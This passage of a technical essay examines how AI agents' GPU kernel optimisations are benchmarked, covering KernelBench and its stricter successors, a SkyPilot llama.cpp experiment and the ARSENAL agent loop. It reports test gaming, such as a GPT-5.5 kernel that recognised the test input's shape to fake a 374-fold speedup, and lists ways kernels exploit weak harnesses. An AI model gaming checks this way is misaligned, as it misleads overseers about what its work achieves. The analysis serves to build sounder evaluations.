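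Two kernels from the paper show that a large speedup can mislead even when the output is right. The first multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one and ran 51 times as fast as the PyTorch baseline. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so the product only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number. The baseline built the full diagonal matrix and multiplied all the zeros too. Ouyang and colleagues had praised an earlier kernel for the same task, with a speedup of 13, as an interesting algorithmic improvement. It is a real structural change, but it takes only one line of ordinary PyTorch.

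The second kernel ran 124 times as fast as its baseline. The task performs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels and applies softmax across the one remaining channel. Softmax outputs add up to one, so with a single entry the output is always exactly 1. The kernel's source code still contains the convolution loops but never uses their result, so a compiler can remove them. The kernel is correct for every ordinary input, but the task is useless for measuring how well a system optimises convolutions.

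For the revision, Sakana built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input shapes and sets of starting weights, measures time in more than one way and includes the backward pass. The system reached speedups of up to 2.5x on forward passes and smaller ones on backward passes.

The revision also used language models to screen out bad proposals before they reached the harness. The models recognised compilation errors with 82% accuracy and numerical errors with 73%. For forward passes, screening raised the share of working kernels among those sent to the GPU from 55–70% to 80–85%. This saves GPU time, but the models make too many errors to replace running the kernel.

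The original archive of about 30,000 kernels stayed in use. When Hari and colleagues compared their agent with it in 2026, they started from the fastest kernel marked correct for each task. If a review found that the kernel exploited the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

### How a kernel test goes wrong

The faults found in KernelBench and its successors fall into seven kinds:

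| Fault in the test | What can pass | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs too uniform | A kernel that is right only for positive or small numbers | Negated, enlarged and shrunken inputs |
| Tolerance too loose | Output with large relative errors | A tolerance matched to the size of the outputs and the number format |
| Outputs nearly constant | A kernel that ignores its input | Measuring whether the output changes with inputs and weights |
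| Reused memory | A kernel that computes nothing | Overwriting old results before the candidate runs |
| Timing that misses work | A kernel that is still running when the clock stops | Waiting for the whole GPU before stopping the clock |
| Weak baseline | Ordinary code that looks like a breakthrough | Comparing with the best standard settings, or with the hardware limit |
| Too few shapes | A kernel that is wrong or slow at other sizes | Retesting on sizes that the agent never saw |

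Zhang and colleagues give an example of the first fault. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and KernelBench's standard inputs lie between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The output was correct for those inputs, so the harness recorded a 374-fold speedup. A single test with negative numbers exposes the error.

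A loose tolerance can let a wrong kernel pass when the correct outputs are tiny. The early KernelBench accepted an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass if every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01. This happens easily with softmax, whose outputs average 0.0001 across 10,000 entries. KernelBench has since become stricter. *KernelAudit* (2026), a comparison of the checks in several kernel systems, lists KernelBench's tolerance as 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Even the 0.0001 limit would accept zeros for a softmax over 100,000 similar inputs, because each output would be about 0.00001.

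A task's output can be nearly constant because of its mathematics or its inputs. The mean of a softmax over *n* entries is always 1/*n*. If a task subtracts 2 from inputs between 0 and 1 and then applies ReLU, the result is always zero. The average of a very large random array barely changes between runs, so a stored answer stays within tolerance.

The memory fault depends on whether the harness runs the reference or the candidate first. If the reference runs first and its result is no longer needed, PyTorch frees that memory and may reuse it for the candidate's output. The memory still holds the correct answer, so a kernel that writes nothing passes and runs in almost no time.

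Timing is difficult because a GPU works separately from the CPU. A program can place work in several queues, which CUDA calls streams, and a timer that measures only one stream misses the work in the others.

Kernels that run very briefly cause another problem, since most of the measured time may be the CPU's overhead in launching them. A good kernel and a mediocre one then look alike. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* therefore enlarged the inputs, which raised the run time of the ReLU task from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds and that of a square matrix multiplication from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds.

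### METR's filtered benchmark

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) was the first large attempt to repair KernelBench. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks because their outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero, barely changed between random seeds or were too uniform across the output array. It was able to keep some other tasks by varying the weights or the spread of the inputs. METR also replaced KernelBench's timing code with Triton's standard timing function and added 14 harder tasks from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

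METR then excluded seventeen solutions that used several CUDA streams, because it could not time them reliably. After a manual inspection, it also removed one that was far too fast, probably because it reused memory.

The measured speedup rose despite the stricter tests. Using the best result from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on each task, the geometric mean speedup was 1.05 with the original KernelBench setup and 1.81 with METR's agent. It reached 2.01 when o3-mini and all the other models were included. METR attributes the increase mainly to the agent, which made up to 300 attempts per task and built new attempts on earlier successful ones. The original setup cost about $1 per task. A benchmark whose weak tests overstate the speedup of individual kernels can therefore still understate what a model can do if it runs the model in too limited a setup.

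METR's average speedup also can never fall below 1, because if every attempt was slower than the reference, METR counted the reference itself, with a speedup of 1. This is reasonable, since a sensible user would use the reference in that case.

Several weaknesses remained. The baseline was still plain PyTorch, each task had one fixed shape, and the tolerance was still 0.01. METR also noted that its agents, which used models from early 2025, could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints when asked, and that none of their kernels were as original as the best human ones.

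### A stronger baseline and hidden inputs

By 2026 the models had improved so much that Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford saw a need for a stricter benchmark. Their KernelBench-Verified changes both the baseline and the inputs.

By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers on the GPU's general-purpose units. The TF32 setting uses the tensor cores instead, with slightly rounded inputs, which can be up to eight times as fast. Many users switch it on, but KernelBench's PyTorch baseline ran without it, so a generated kernel that merely called NVIDIA's library with TF32 on seemed to beat PyTorch by a wide margin. Switching TF32 on for the baseline made it more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

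Each kernel must also pass hidden correctness tests with the standard inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The larger inputs expose overflow, the smaller ones expose errors near zero, and the negated ones expose shortcuts like the one for ReLU.

GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88 under the new ones, which was still the best of seven models. On the fusion tasks of Level 2, the stronger baseline caused nearly all of the fall, reducing the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on the single operations of Level 1, where they reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 and the stronger baseline lowered it further to 0.90.

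The kernels still have some value despite the mean of 0.88. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 52% of the Level 1 tasks, 65% of Level 2 and 32% of Level 3, and a user could keep PyTorch for the rest. With METR's floor, the average would have been above 1. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model only five independent attempts, with no chance to learn from a measurement, so their result does not estimate what an agent in a loop can do. It also covers only models available in May 2026.

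They also measured peak GPU memory use, which a speed test ignores. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more than PyTorch did. A large model often fills most of the GPU's memory, so a kernel that needs more might not fit.

### Shapes the agent never saw

KernelBench-Verified changes the input values but keeps their shapes. Zhang and colleagues argue that writing a kernel for one particular shape is a legitimate optimisation, because a fixed size lets the compiler unroll loops and plan memory in advance. This is reasonable for a service that always runs the same shape, but relying on one shape is a serious weakness in a kernel for a general library.

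Lange and colleagues tested this in robust-kbench by running optimised kernels at other sizes. Their kernels for layer normalisation and for a linear layer with ReLU lost performance, but the kernel for a block of the image network ResNet kept its advantage.

AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, released in May 2026, includes such a retest: after the agent has finished, the benchmark tests its kernel on configurations that the agent never saw. The benchmark runs complete coding agents on AMD's own GPUs, gives each the same task in an isolated workspace, and checks in turn that the result compiles, is correct and is fast. Its 196 tasks are of three kinds: improving an existing Triton kernel, improving an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and writing a HIP kernel from PyTorch code.

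| Task | Best mean speedup | On unseen configurations |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch to HIP | 6.89× | many more incorrect results |
| HIP to HIP | 6.69× | mostly holds |
| Triton to Triton | 2.13× | mostly holds |

The three speedups come from the best configurations of Cursor Agent, Claude Code and Codex. They have different baselines, so they do not show that agents are better at HIP than at Triton. The retest is more informative. On most kinds of task, the agents' kernels were almost always correct in the configurations the agents had been given, but the kernels written from scratch failed much more often in new configurations.

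A likely reason is that an existing kernel already handles general sizes, and an agent that edits it tends to keep that code. An agent that starts from PyTorch would have to write that code itself, but can pass a test with fixed shapes without it. If so, structural changes need broader tests than micro-optimisations do, because they discard more working code. AutoKernel's sweep over input sizes guards against the same problem, but its agent can see those sizes.

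### What a passed test establishes

Ouyang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A kernel with fixed shapes and bounded loops has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to test, since even 1,000 32-bit numbers can take 2³²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of values. Formal proof can sometimes replace testing, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest it as future work.

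Random tests do give some statistical evidence. If a kernel fails on a fraction *q* of the inputs that the harness might draw, it passes *n* independent tests with probability

```
P(pass all n tests) = (1 − q)^n
```

A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs passes five tests 95% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 300 tests. The odds of catching an error are often better in practice, because one input array may contain millions of numbers, and an error that affects one number in 100,000 will almost certainly show up somewhere in it.

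But *q* refers only to inputs that the harness might draw. For the ReLU shortcut with inputs between 0 and 1, *q* is zero, so no number of such tests would find the error. Ouyang and colleagues chose five inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. The 50 kernels that passed five tests also passed 100, and the kernels with wrong values failed every test. This shows that more inputs of the same kind would have added little, but the 50 kernels could still be wrong for other inputs.

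Mutation analysis measures how good a test is by planting small faults in correct programs and counting how many the test catches. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) applies this to KernelBench with 8,215 faulty kernels, each giving a wrong result on at least one known input. KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more of them than the official test. Its tighter tolerance accounted for 4.5 points and its hidden inputs for 4.0.

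Choosing inputs for each task worked even better. The official input plus one extra, chosen to expose as many of the remaining faults as possible, outperformed the stricter benchmarks while using half as many inputs. Stricter tests can also reject correct kernels, as one method that used random unusual inputs did 107 times.

A false result does more damage in a search loop than in a benchmark table. Once a kernel with a false 374x speedup holds the best time, the harness rejects every real improvement, and the log shows no progress however good the agent's ideas are. The agent may also copy the kernel's shortcut into later candidates, because the log records it as the most successful edit.

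*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that guards against this by testing each new leader, the best kernel found so far, more strictly than other candidates. Every kernel must pass the benchmark's official test. When one becomes the leader, the system also runs it on new sizes, including some above the official range, and on extreme values. If it fails, it loses its place and the system notifies the program that directs the search. After the first part of the run, only 2.6% of all candidates went through these extra tests, but they included 94.9% of the new leaders. Of the leaders tested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed outright.

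## llama.cpp: a first wave of edits that made no difference

A good test shows which edits to keep, but the agent still has to choose which edits to try. *Research-Driven Agents* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment from SkyPilot, whose software runs jobs on rented cloud machines. The agent began with four poor choices, and a short calculation would have revealed why they were poor.

SkyPilot gave Claude Code four cloud machines and told it to make llama.cpp faster on CPUs. This open-source program runs language models on ordinary computers, including those without a GPU. The test model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, most of them stored in about four bits each. The agent ran more than 30 trials in about three hours, using a version of the autoresearch loop. The machines cost $20 and the language model $9.

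The benchmark measured two speeds. In prompt processing, the model reads 512 tokens and can work on many at once. In text generation, it writes 128 tokens one after another.

### Four edits to the inner loop

At first the agent had only the source code to go on. It went straight to the code that multiplies the 4-bit weights, where the program spends most of its time, and tried four micro-optimisations:

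| Edit | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Fetching data into the cache early | +0.8% |
| Unrolling the loop, with two running totals instead of one | +0.9% |
| Removing a temporary buffer | −2.8% |
| Moving the calculation of block boundaries out of the loop | +0.6% |

SkyPilot counts all four results as noise. That is a safe reading of the three gains, because text generation varied by about 1% between runs even on a quiet machine, but the loss may have been real.

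The agent then worked out why the edits had failed. It wrote that memory bandwidth limited text generation, so changing the arithmetic would barely speed it up, and that it should look for ways to reduce memory traffic instead.

### Why faster arithmetic could not help

To generate one token, the CPU has to read practically all of the model's weights from main memory. TinyLlama takes up 606 MiB, and the program generated about 49 tokens per second:

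```
606 MiB                           = 635 MB per token
635 MB × 49 tokens per second     = 31 GB per second
```

According to SkyPilot, this is close to the most the machine's memory can deliver. Multiplying the weights faster doesn't help while the CPU is waiting for them to arrive from memory.

SkyPilot's measurements of prompt processing support the diagnosis. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 2.2 billion operations, so generating 49 tokens per second takes about 108 billion operations per second. The same processor read a prompt at 211 tokens per second, which takes about 463 billion operations per second. The arithmetic units were therefore working at less than a quarter of their possible speed during generation. Prompt processing is faster because the program can use each weight it fetches for many tokens.

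SkyPilot argues that the agent lacked the knowledge to see this, because source code doesn't include the memory bandwidth of the machine it will run on. But the agent gave the correct explanation as soon as it saw the four results, so it evidently knew about memory limits and hadn't applied that knowledge before choosing its edits. The mistake wasted little time, since a trial took about five minutes and the four machines ran in parallel.

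### What the agent read

SkyPilot had added a research step to the loop. Between waves of trials, the agent read papers on fusing operations, including FlashAttention, and studied other programs that do the same job as llama.cpp. One was ik_llama.cpp, a modified copy (a fork) optimised for speed.

Some of the best ideas were already in use. The fork's rearrangement of the weights in memory had made prompt processing 2.9 times as fast, but llama.cpp had since adopted it, and the agent confirmed that it was active in the benchmark.

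Others were too difficult to carry over. A paper called Blockbuster proposes fusing a whole feed-forward block, the part of each layer that follows attention, into a single pass. The agent could not build this because llama.cpp's function for joining matrices does not work with the rearranged 4-bit weights. A smaller version, which joined only two of the block's matrices, crashed for the same reason. Both would have required changing the code that loads the model.

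SkyPilot found the rival programs more useful than the papers. The agent also compared llama.cpp's CPU code with its backends for other hardware, such as CUDA for NVIDIA GPUs, and noticed a fusion that the CPU code lacked.

### The five edits that stayed

The agent kept five edits:

- In the standard softmax code, one pass over the scores replaced separate passes for copying, scaling and masking.
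- In RMSNorm, one pass replaced a copy followed by a multiplication.
- When the program converts intermediate results to the number format of the multiplication, it now divides the work among processor cores by rows if there are many rows and by single elements if there are few.
- RMSNorm and the multiplication that follows it became one operation.
- In flash attention, one pass over a tile of scores replaced separate passes for scaling them, adding the mask and finding the maximum.

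Four of these are fusions, and so structural changes on a small scale. The fourth edit was the one the agent took from the GPU backends. RMSNorm divides a vector *x* by the root of its mean square, and the model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight *w*:

```
before:   y[i] = x[i] * scale         (pass 1)
          y[i] = y[i] * w[i]          (pass 2)

after:    y[i] = x[i] * scale * w[i]  (one pass)
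```

The first version did not help. The new loop handled one number at a time, whereas the old passes used SIMD instructions, which process several at once, and this cancelled the gain from saving a pass. The agent rewrote the loop with SIMD instructions for both Intel and ARM processors, but the effect of this edit alone was still within noise.

The fusion also contained a bug, which the agent found when it reviewed its own changes. The fused code never stores the intermediate result, so any other operation that needs that result would read uninitialised memory. llama.cpp already has a function that checks for such cases, and the agent switched to it.

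This edit did so little because the vector it affects is small. For a single token in TinyLlama, the vector has 2,048 entries and takes up 8 KB, which fits easily into the processor's fastest cache. The agent was right to try to reduce memory traffic, but the fusion only saves a trip to that cache. The program still reads 635 MB of weights from main memory for every token, and none of the five edits reduces that amount.

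### Testing the 15%

SkyPilot's headline result is that text generation with flash attention became 15% faster on an Intel processor and 5% faster on an ARM one. The table gives all of SkyPilot's before-and-after comparisons in tokens per second. Each figure is the average of five runs, and the number after ± is the standard deviation, according to the benchmark's documentation distributed by Debian.

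| Test | Before | After | Change | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first three edits, no flash attention: prompt | 210.65 ± 0.64 | 215.97 ± 1.52 | +2.5% | 7.2 |
| The same: generation | 48.90 ± 0.50 | 49.33 ± 0.37 | +0.9% | 1.5 |
| Intel, all edits, flash attention: prompt | 241.24 ± 2.24 | 244.22 ± 1.78 | +1.2% | 2.3 |
| The same: generation | 41.37 ± 19.24 | 47.62 ± 0.59 | +15.1% | 0.7 |
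| ARM, all edits, flash attention: prompt | 292.99 ± 2.47 | 298.56 ± 4.28 | +1.9% | 2.5 |
| The same: generation | 94.07 ± 19.87 | 98.77 ± 2.59 | +5.0% | 0.5 |

The last column compares each difference with its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the measurement. For two averages of *n* runs with standard deviations *s₁* and *s₂*, this is

```
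standard error = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)
```

The headline gain of 6.25 tokens per second is smaller than its standard error, which is √(19.24²/5 + 0.59²/5) = 8.6 tokens per second. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously.

With a mean of 41.37 and such a large spread, at least one of the five original runs must have reached about 50 tokens per second, which is more than the edited version's average. Four runs at 50 and one at 7 would give almost exactly the published figures. In that case, the original code would normally have been faster, and one interrupted run would account for the entire gain. By the same reasoning, at least one original run on the ARM processor must have reached about 103 tokens per second, compared with an average of 98.77 after the edits. The benchmark can record every run, so SkyPilot's logs might show whether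 this happened, but the post gives only averages and standard deviations.

Amdahl's law also makes a 15% gain implausible. SkyPilot estimates that matrix multiplication takes about 95% of the running time. The edits did not speed it up, so even removing all the other work would have made the program only about 5% faster.

SkyPilot attributes the large gain to attention taking up more of the time during text generation. This may be true of long texts, but the test generated only 128 tokens. TinyLlama has 22 layers with 32 attention heads each, so even for the last token the program computes only about 90,000 attention scores but reads 1.1 billion weights.

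The flash-attention edit may not have run during text generation. It changes llama.cpp's tiled attention code, which the developers added for prompt processing, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7833*. Text generation later got its own faster path, but loci-dev (2026) reports in *UPSTREAM PR #19209* that this path starts only at 512 tokens of context.

SkyPilot's figures also suggest a better choice of settings. Without flash attention, the original program generated 48.90 tokens per second, slightly more than the edited program with it. For prompts, however, switching on flash attention, which was already part of llama.cpp, raised the speed by 14.5%, from 210.65 to 241.24 tokens per second. That is several times the gain from any of the agent's edits, although the two measurements come from separate comparisons.

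The gains in prompt processing are more believable. The first three edits made it 2.5% faster, far more than the variation between runs, and it makes sense that removing passes helps more when the processor is not waiting for weights.

### Noisy machines and a faulty script

Several customers share each of these cloud machines, and SkyPilot saw speeds vary by up to 30% depending on what the others were doing. One trial seemed to give a 2.1% gain, which disappeared when the agent measured the baseline again.

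SkyPilot therefore trusts a result only if the standard deviation is below 2% of the mean. In its published instructions for other users, SkyPilot also tells the agent to replace any machine where the standard deviation exceeds 5% of the mean. Neither headline result meets the 2% limit, because the standard deviation for the original version was 47% of the mean on the Intel machine and 21% on the ARM one.

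SkyPilot suggests another explanation for the spread. The fused code writes fewer intermediate results to the cache, which might make its speed steadier. The original version was the erratic one on both processors, which supports this explanation. But the original version's prompt speed varied by less than 1% in the same two comparisons, and a slowdown caused by other customers would fit the figures at least as well. Repeating the original measurement on a quiet machine would have taken a few minutes.

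Even the 2% rule is too lenient for small edits. With a standard deviation of 2% and five runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 1.3%, so the harness could not distinguish the first wave's gains of less than 1% from zero. It would need 32 runs of each version to detect a 1% gain at two standard errors.

The benchmark script, which the agent had written itself, also had a bug. It searched the benchmark's output for a field that did not exist, so it reported 14 tokens per second for text generation instead of 52. Several trials ran against false baselines before SkyPilot noticed. The published instructions now require the agent to compare the script's output with the benchmark's own figures before the first trial, and never to change the script after that.

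### Whether reading helped

The research step changed what the agent tried. Its first four edits were all attempts to make one loop faster. Afterwards, it looked for passes over memory that it could remove and for fusions that existed elsewhere. SkyPilot credits the last two of the five edits to this research.

However, the agent was not run a second time without the research step, and it had already decided to reduce memory traffic when it diagnosed the first wave. It could have found the softmax and first RMSNorm fusions from the CPU code alone, where the separate passes are next to each other. The combined RMSNorm and multiplication, the idea with the clearest origin, came from the GPU code in llama.cpp's own repository, so an agent that read more of the project might have found it without papers or rival programs.

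Reading did not stop the agent from trying micro-optimisations either. Its failed trials included different tile sizes for flash attention, where the default was already the best; another attempt at early fetching, which the processor was already doing; and a change to avoid loading the same data three times, although the compiler had already removed the repeated loads.

These failures also show a weakness in a rule that SkyPilot added to its instructions. Under that rule, if an edit to the most time-consuming function brings no improvement, the agent should conclude that memory is probably the limit and change direction at once. But an edit can also fail to help because the compiler was already making the same optimisation. The calculation with the model's size and speed is a better test, and the agent can do it before the first trial.

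Reading is therefore a plausible remedy for drift, but the llama.cpp run offers little evidence that it makes programs faster. In a later case, documentation did not help an agent that had stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. SkyPilot also tried its method on older projects, such as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite, and found only gains too small to distinguish from noise. It attributes the small gains to the decades of work that hundreds of contributors had already put into these projects.

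### Liquid: a bottleneck visible in the source

A similar loop had worked well on Liquid, a template engine that the online-shop company Shopify has maintained for about 20 years, so age alone does not explain those results. Liquid turns templates into web pages. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran a coding agent on it with no research step. About 120 experiments led to 93 commits, which together cut parsing and rendering time by 53%. All 974 unit tests still passed.

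Most of these edits were micro-optimisations. Willison (2026) reports in *Shopify/liquid* that the agent replaced a general text-scanning tool with a direct search for single bytes, which alone cut parsing time by about 12%. It also stored the text forms of the numbers from 0 to 999, so the program no longer had to create them 267 times per page. The agent could see this unnecessary work in the source code, and removing it saved time because the processor was busy doing it, whereas during llama.cpp's text generation the processor was mostly waiting.

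An agent can sometimes also find a structural change in the source code. Shopify describes an earlier run on the build process for its interface components. The agent noticed that one build compiled all the components and then passed them to a tool that compiled them again from the original files. Fixing this, along with other changes, made the build 65% faster. An engineer then removed the agent's unacceptable shortcuts, so the final gain may have been smaller.

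Lütke called the Liquid result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some edits may suit the benchmark's templates better than other people's. But one part of it has held up in an outside test. jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, timed the step that splits a template into pieces. It took 376 microseconds in the released version and 219 in the agent's, with a variation of 0.1%. jg-rp's own version took 196 microseconds, so the agent had not found every possible speedup even in this small part of the program.

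## An autonomous agent that stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3

Researchers at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University built ARSENAL, an agent that received manuals, profiler results and lessons from earlier trials at every step, whereas SkyPilot's agent had to find its own reading material. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how ARSENAL tried to match FlashAttention-3 and stalled at about half its speed.

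The researchers use ARSENAL as the comparison for their own method, KernelSeek, in which a person questions the agent. KernelSeek reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same tests. A weak ARSENAL makes KernelSeek look better, so the researchers' explanations for ARSENAL's failure need checking against the evidence. Others can do this because the full logs are public.

### The task and the loop

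ARSENAL had to write a replacement for FlashAttention-3 as a single CUDA file for the H200, a Hopper GPU. It could not use CUTLASS, cuBLAS or similar libraries, so it had to write its own code to arrange data in shared memory and plan register use, tasks that CUTLASS handles for FlashAttention-3.

The goal was a kernel at least as fast as FlashAttention-3 on 26 configurations, which differed in features such as the length of the query vectors and the memory layout of keys and values. A language model running on the new kernel also had to produce exactly the same tokens as before. The speed target was demanding because FlashAttention-3 already uses most of a Hopper GPU's peak rate.

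A fixed Python program, the orchestrator, ran the loop. Each step went as follows:

1. The orchestrator chose one of sixteen hand-written options, such as tensor-core instructions or warp specialisation, according to the bottleneck that the profiler had named.
2. It started a new session of Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote one new version of the kernel and stopped.
3. It built this candidate, checked it for forbidden libraries, compared its output on all 26 configurations and timed it against FlashAttention-3.
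4. It promoted a correct candidate to champion (the best version so far) if the slowest configuration, measured relative to FlashAttention-3, had improved by more than 3%.
5. It saved a lesson for later sessions.

The typical prompt was 22,600 characters long, and 37% of it was reference material, including passages from NVIDIA's manuals and hints from three kernel libraries. The agent also read the champion's source code at every step. After eight steps without a promotion, the orchestrator opened a new branch for a rewrite.

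### Result

By step 35, after about 45 hours, the champion had reached a geometric mean of 0.48 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. Its slowest configuration ran at 0.24 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, and none matched it. Another 98 steps over the next 18 hours brought no real gain. Then the model's login credentials expired and the orchestrator spent 180 steps remeasuring old kernels, so the logs contain 313 steps, although the model took part in only 133.

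A person also rolled the run back three times, discarding 117 steps on top of the 133 counted. The total of 250 is close to the number of model sessions, 253, which cost $660. The agent therefore probably made nearly twice as many attempts as were counted.

Oliaro and colleagues modelled ARSENAL partly on AVO, NVIDIA's system for attention kernels. AVO's agent directs its own work, whereas ARSENAL's orchestrator chose the option for every step. Unattended agents do not always stall, since Chen and colleagues report that AVO beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

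### A higher score for the same code

The paper's abstract gives ARSENAL's best result as 0.50 rather than 0.48. The higher figure belongs to the champion from step 112, but according to the logs, its code is byte-for-byte identical to the candidate from step 104. ARSENAL measured this code again 54 times, and one reading happened to pass the 3% threshold, so the apparent improvement was measurement noise.

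Such an accident is likely in a long run. If a single reading of unchanged code passes the threshold with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* readings does so is

```
P(false promotion) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 54, this is 66%. The threshold was also narrow for a rule based on one configuration. In later tests on H200 GPUs, Oliaro and colleagues found that the speed ratio for a single configuration typically varied by 1% between repeats, but sometimes by up to 6%.

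Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. The best of several noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. When the loop chose between versions using 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These figures do not carry over to kernel timings, but a loop that keeps whichever kernel measures faster has the same bias.

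A lucky reading can also block later improvements. If the champion's recorded speed is 3% too high and the next candidate must beat the record by 3%, the candidate needs a real gain of about 6%. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, though they did not isolate it as a cause. Timing the champion again alongside each candidate would avoid the problem.

Raising the threshold would keep out more noise but also more real gains. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes this problem in an agent loop for an accelerator made by FuriosaAI. The loop began with a 3% threshold, but few changes passed because most single changes gained less than that. Later it compared each candidate with the best kernel in up to 11 pairs of runs, which let it accept smaller gains. This test still passes a candidate with no real gain 7–9% of the time, so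 the loop also required an estimated gain of at least 0.5% before it submitted a kernel to the competition.

### Thirty-six branches from one step

ARSENAL opened 37 branches for rewrites, and 36 of them started from the same step. The orchestrator, not the model, chose the starting points. Its rule was to go back to the version from just before progress stopped, and progress stopped only once. This makes the shared starting point weaker evidence for Oliaro and colleagues' claim that the menu of sixteen options confined the search.

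Most of the branches probably opened after the credentials expired, when no model was working on them. A branch opened for every eight steps without a promotion, so the 98 unproductive steps account for only about 12 branches.

The candidates are better evidence, because after step 35 every one was a local edit of the same design, even though the branches were meant for rewrites. This is drift as defined at the start, since at least twice the speed was possible on the same hardware.

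The menu included warp specialisation, on which FlashAttention-3 depends, and persistent scheduling, in which blocks stay on the chip and process one tile after another. The menu therefore probably restricted the agent less than the rule of one option, one session and one candidate per step. A kernel like FlashAttention-3 needs several of these changes at once, because warp specialisation gains little on its own.

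At step 112 the agent wrote that the only remaining way out of the stall was a completely new kernel with warp specialisation, persistent scheduling and one block per multiprocessor. It then dismissed the idea as "outside this branch's mandate and measured to lose", although a slow first measurement is normal for an untuned design.

In Chun's loop, by contrast, when a kernel's agents run out of ideas, a new agent redesigns the kernel from the hardware's limits instead of from the current code. Redesigning one kernel produced one of the largest single improvements late in the run, and all three final kernels took at most 1.25 times as long as moving their weights from memory would. But there was no comparison run without this rule, so how much it contributed is unknown.

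### Reading mostly its own kernel

Oliaro and colleagues write that ARSENAL did not lack information. Besides the material in its prompts, it had 1.6 GB of reference code on disk. Yet 82% of the text it read through tool calls was its own kernel. It consulted the documentation only 92 times in 246 sessions, mostly to justify leaving something unchanged.

The design accounts for part of the 82%. Each session started with no memory of the code, so the agent had to reread the kernel every time, while the orchestrator had already put documentation into the prompt. The corresponding figure for KernelSeek is 26%, but KernelSeek worked in long sessions, received no material in advance and could fetch whatever it needed.

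According to the logs, the agent stalled despite having plenty of reference material. Only a second run without the material could show whether it helped at all. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) made a small comparison of this kind for profiler hints, with 20 trials that had live hints and 20 that did not. The best times were 2.496 milliseconds with hints and 2.484 without, a difference within the noise. But both groups came within 5% of their best time on the first attempt and then hit the same limit, so there was little left for the hints to improve.

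### Lessons stored as fixed conclusions

Every session started afresh, so ARSENAL relied on written lessons to remember earlier trials. According to one entry, a configuration had definitively reached the limit of 65,536 registers per multiprocessor. FlashAttention-3 runs on the same chip without hitting that limit, so the obstacle was the design the agent had chosen.

The lesson was true of one kernel, but the agent had recorded it as a fact about the hardware. A later session that relied on it would have no reason to try a design that uses registers differently. Each entry was supposed to include the change, the hypothesis, the outcome and its cause. But the recorded cause was an earlier session's conclusion, and Oliaro and colleagues found that later sessions inherited such conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

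*Belief Memory* (2026) illustrates the same error with an agent whose requests to an online service time out several times. If the agent stores only that the service failed, it will avoid the service in later sessions and never find out that the fault was temporary. If it also stored the other possible explanations, it could decide to try again.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that agents often do worse with stored conclusions than with plain records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task type, agents that could look up records of earlier attempts did better than agents that could look up rules derived from those attempts. The largest gap was in online shopping, where one model succeeded on 50.7% of the tasks with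 records and 38.3% with rules. A third design beat both in all nine combinations. It stored only records, wrote new advice for each task when this seemed useful, and then deleted the advice.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that free-form lessons often help in cases very similar to the original but do harm where they no longer apply, and that broad, vague lessons do more harm than specific ones. It recommends testing each lesson as a hypothesis before storing it. ARSENAL's register lesson would have failed this test once the agent compared its kernel with FlashAttention-3.

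These studies make it plausible that the lessons held ARSENAL back, and its memory did contain a false entry. Oliaro and colleagues go further and call the knowledge store "actively harmful", but showing that would require a comparison with a run that had no such store. Fresh sessions also don't have to rely on summaries. *CompoundingKernel* describes a system that archives every correct kernel with its ancestry, so that a later agent can return to the code itself.

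### Tools that examined only the kernel

ARSENAL's profiler, machine-instruction analysis and memory checker all examined the kernel, but none measured the CPU's work before each launch. KernelSeek later found a delay of 2 to 5 microseconds per call in that work, and removing it raised KernelSeek's mean speed from 1.02 to 1.13 times that of FlashAttention-3.

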